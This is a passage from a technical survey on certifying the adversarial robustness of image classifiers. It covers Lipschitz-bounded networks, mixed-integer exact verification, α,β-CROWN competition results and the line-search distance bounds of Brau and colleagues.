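Networks built to provide these guarantees are less accurate, especially on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes poor performance on datasets such as ImageNet as the main criticism of this approach, and tries to overcome it with networks of up to a billion parameters. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet at $\varepsilon=36/255$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the lower bound is at least $\varepsilon$. Training is still so demanding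 that one of the paper's experiments used only 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The guarantees apply to networks built for the purpose, so they don't help someone measure an existing ordinary network.

For an existing network, a local constant is usually much smaller than a global one. If $L_k(r)$ is valid within distance $r$ of the input, the distance to rival $k$ is at least the smaller of $r$ and $g_k(x)/L_k(r)$. In the example with D, the gradient of D's gap has length at most $40r$ within distance $r$. This lower bound is largest at $r=0.283$, where it equals 0.283. The true minimum is therefore between 0.283 and the 0.5 that the attacks found, which is consistent with its actual value of 0.4.

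A local constant has to be proved rather than estimated from random samples. The largest sampled gradient can't exceed the true maximum and is usually smaller, so dividing by it can give a "lower bound" above the true distance. CLEVER, an earlier method, estimates the constant this way. When Brau and colleagues tested it with 20 gradients per class, its bound exceeded the best known distance for 32% to 67% of images, depending on the dataset. CLEVER's recommended setting is about 512,000 gradients, so these results apply only to very small samples.

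### Exact verification with many classes

An exact verifier considers every possible state of the network. Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input $z$, known to lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. These constraints describe its output $y$ exactly:

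$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$. A solver can then minimise the size of the perturbation subject to these constraints and the requirement that some other class scores higher than the current one. Each unit that can be on or off adds a binary variable and may double the number of cases. A unit needs no binary variable if the bounds show that it is always on or always off.

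To prove that a classifier is robust within a given perturbation size, the verifier has to rule out all $K-1$ rival classes. Bounds that are quick to compute can eliminate many of them before the slower search begins. In the three-rival example with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.49, A's score can reach at most $-0.51$ and B's at most $-0.04$, both below the current class's score of 0. C's score can reach 0.03, so only C needs an exact check.

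Tjeng and colleagues eliminate a class when its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. The table shows how many classes they eliminated on MNIST, where each image has nine rival classes, at an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size of 0.1.

| Network and training | Classes eliminated | Units that can be on or off | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional, certified training | 6.57 | 121 | 3.5 s |
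| Smaller convolutional, adversarial training | 3.14 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 6.87 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 4.77 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, another certified training method | 0.00 | 298 | 312 s |

The two smaller convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long. The difference is due to certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss and so tends to produce a network that is easier to verify.

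With many classes, the bounds have to eliminate nearly all rivals. If fast bounds removed 73% of rivals from a 1,000-class network, as they did from the smaller certified one, about 270 would remain. Bounding the gap between two class scores directly can eliminate more rivals than bounding each score separately, because subtracting the last layer's weights for the two classes first cancels any movement the scores share, such as the $10x_1$ above.

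#### Exact distances against lower bounds

Exact solutions also show how loose the lower bounds from faster methods are. On small MNIST networks ($K=10$), Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to a chosen target class for 100 images. Under $\ell_\infty$, this distance was more than twice the best lower bound from the faster methods they compared, and the difference grew with network depth. An attack's distance can't be smaller than the exact one, so it is also more than twice that lower bound.

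On such networks, the lower bound is therefore further from the true minimum than the attack's result is. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.10 and a fast lower bound is 0.05, the true minimum is probably much closer to 0.10. Assuming the same for large networks with many classes is risky because exact answers are unavailable there.

#### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Current verifiers combine fast bounds with a search that splits the problem into cases whenever the bounds are too loose. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. It computes bounds by replacing each ReLU with linear upper and lower limits and carrying these through the network.

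On CIFAR-100, the competition used two residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the 200 cases within 100 seconds each, proving robustness in 127 and finding an adversarial example in 33. The benchmark excluded images that a simple version of α,β-CROWN's bounds could verify, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

SuperSimple, a baseline that runs PGD and then a simple bound calculation, found adversarial examples in just as many of these cases but proved none robust. On this benchmark, the sophisticated search therefore helped only with proving robustness. Both tools may have missed adversarial examples in the 40 unsolved cases.

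Ladner and colleagues also report results for networks with certified training, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the number of images that timed out to the number certified gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ size | Classes | Network | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
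| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | Standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 200 | Standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 200 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The 200-class networks timed out less often than the ten-class networks at 2/255, so the number of classes is not the main obstacle here. Network width and training method seem to matter more, although the perturbation sizes also differ. The drawback of verifiability is clearer in the accuracy, since both TinyImageNet networks classify only about 41% to 42% of unperturbed images correctly.

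Full ImageNet is still at the limit of what the competition attempts. The competition has only one ImageNet network, a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, and only 18 test cases for it, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. Its benchmark for vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images uses networks with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

#### Using a verifier to check an attack

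A verifier checks one perturbation size at a time, but a binary search over sizes can find the minimal distance. A single check can also bound an attack's error. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.10 and the verifier proves that none exists closer than 0.09, the attack's distance is at most about 11% larger than the true minimum.

Most of the competition's image benchmarks use $\ell_\infty$, and their proofs give only weak lower bounds on $\ell_2$ distance. For example, an $\ell_\infty$ proof at 1/255 also covers every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to 1/255, but that is only 0.004, far below typical $\ell_2$ distances. Tjeng and colleagues' formulation can minimise $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ directly, but only on networks small enough for an exact solver.

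A minimal perturbation ends at a tie between classes, where tiny rounding differences can change the decision. The competition therefore reruns every reported adversarial example in one fixed software environment and puts those that succeed only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ in a separate category. Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one tool, NeuralSAT, and one for α,β-CROWN.

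### A provable estimation error near the boundary

Brau and colleagues take a different approach and bound the error of a simple line search. Their Closest Boundary strategy follows a straight line against the gradient of each gap until the scores tie. Let $t$ be the length of the shortest of these lines and $d$ the true $\ell_2$ distance, with no limits on the pixel values. The line ends at a tie, so $d\le t$. They prove that, for inputs close enough to the boundary,

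$$\frac{t}{\rho}\ <\ d\ \le\ t ,$$

where $\rho$ is a number between $\sqrt2$ and 2. With their preferred value of 1.461, a line of length 0.5 means that the true distance is between 0.342 and 0.5.

The proof for one rival is geometric. Let $p$ be the boundary point closest to the input, at distance $d$, and suppose that two conditions hold:

- The gradient at the input is within an angle $\alpha$ of the perpendicular at $p$.
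- Within distance $d$ of $p$, the boundary stays within $\beta d$ of the flat surface that touches it at $p$.

To be sure of crossing the boundary, the line must advance by $(1+\beta)d$ in the perpendicular direction. Because it may be tilted by up to $\alpha$, its length can be up to $(1+\beta)d/\cos\alpha$. Brau and colleagues set $\beta=\cos2\alpha$, which simplifies this bound to $2d\cos\alpha$, so $\rho=2\cos\alpha$. A smaller $\rho$ allows a larger tilt but requires a flatter boundary.

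#### The regularity assumptions

Both conditions hold in a strip around the boundary if the gap is infinitely differentiable, its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and the boundary doesn't extend to infinity. ReLU networks aren't smooth, but Brau and colleagues argue that one can treat a network as a rounded version of a smooth function. The gradient assumption excludes the variant of the three-rival example in which B's score levels off, because B's gradient is zero exactly where B ties.

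For $\rho=1.461$, the strip extends on each side of the boundary by at least

$$0.135\times\frac{\text{shortest gradient near the boundary}}{\text{largest curvature near the boundary}}.$$

Here curvature means the size of the gap's second derivatives. If the gap is linear, the curvature is zero and the strip is unlimited. For D, the gradient has a length of 16 at the boundary and the curvature is 40, so the formula guarantees a strip of at most 0.054. The origin is 0.4 away, well outside the strip. The gradient there is also zero, so the line search has no direction to follow.

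#### Extending the bound to many classes

The Closest Boundary strategy applies the theorem to each of the $K-1$ gaps and takes the shortest line. The guaranteed strip is as wide as the narrowest strip among the class pairs, so adding classes can narrow it but never widen it. Each line requires one gradient and about 16 forward passes. With 1,000 classes, each image requires about 17,000 passes, which take about three minutes at 10 milliseconds each.

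To avoid this, Brau and colleagues also propose the Fast Outer Boundary strategy, which runs one search on the smallest gap, $f_c-\max_{k\neq c}f_k$. It takes about 17 passes regardless of the number of classes. But it follows the runner-up's gradient, which may point away from the nearest boundary, and the smallest gap has a kink wherever the runner-up changes.

#### What the experiments support

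They tested both strategies on four networks, including one that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances over correctly classified images that were not too far from the boundary. "Best attack" is the smallest distance found by DeepFool, DDN or a long penalty search. The next-to-last column is the Closest Boundary average divided by 1.461.

| Data | Classes | Best attack | Closest Boundary | Fast Outer Boundary | Claimed lower bound | Estimated strip |
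|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.172 | 1.467 | 1.645 | 1.004 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.255 | 0.385 | 0.455 | 0.264 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.508 | 0.331 | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1.204 | 1.667 | 2.221 | 1.141 | 0.58 |

The ratio of the best attack's average distance to the claimed lower bound is 1.17 on MNIST and 1.06 on the traffic signs, but 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. A valid lower bound cannot give a ratio below 1, so dividing by 1.461 must fail to give a valid lower bound for many images outside the strip. The strips are narrow compared with the average distances and contain only 11% to 16% of the tested images.

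The single search loses the most accuracy on the traffic signs, where its average distance is 33% larger than Closest Boundary's, compared with 5% to 18% on the ten-class datasets. Its estimated strip is also much narrower there, at 0.15 instead of 0.58. We would expect this if following the runner-up becomes riskier with more classes, but one 43-class network is not enough to establish a trend.

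Even inside the strip, the guarantee isn't proven for these networks, because computing the strip's true width requires knowing the gradients and curvature all along the boundary. Brau and colleagues instead estimate the width from 60% of the test images, using the smallest distance at which the inequality fails. Inside the resulting strips, the claimed lower bound still exceeded the best attack's distance for one to four images per dataset. The true number of failures could be higher, because the comparison uses the best of three attacks as the true distance, and all three may have missed a smaller perturbation.
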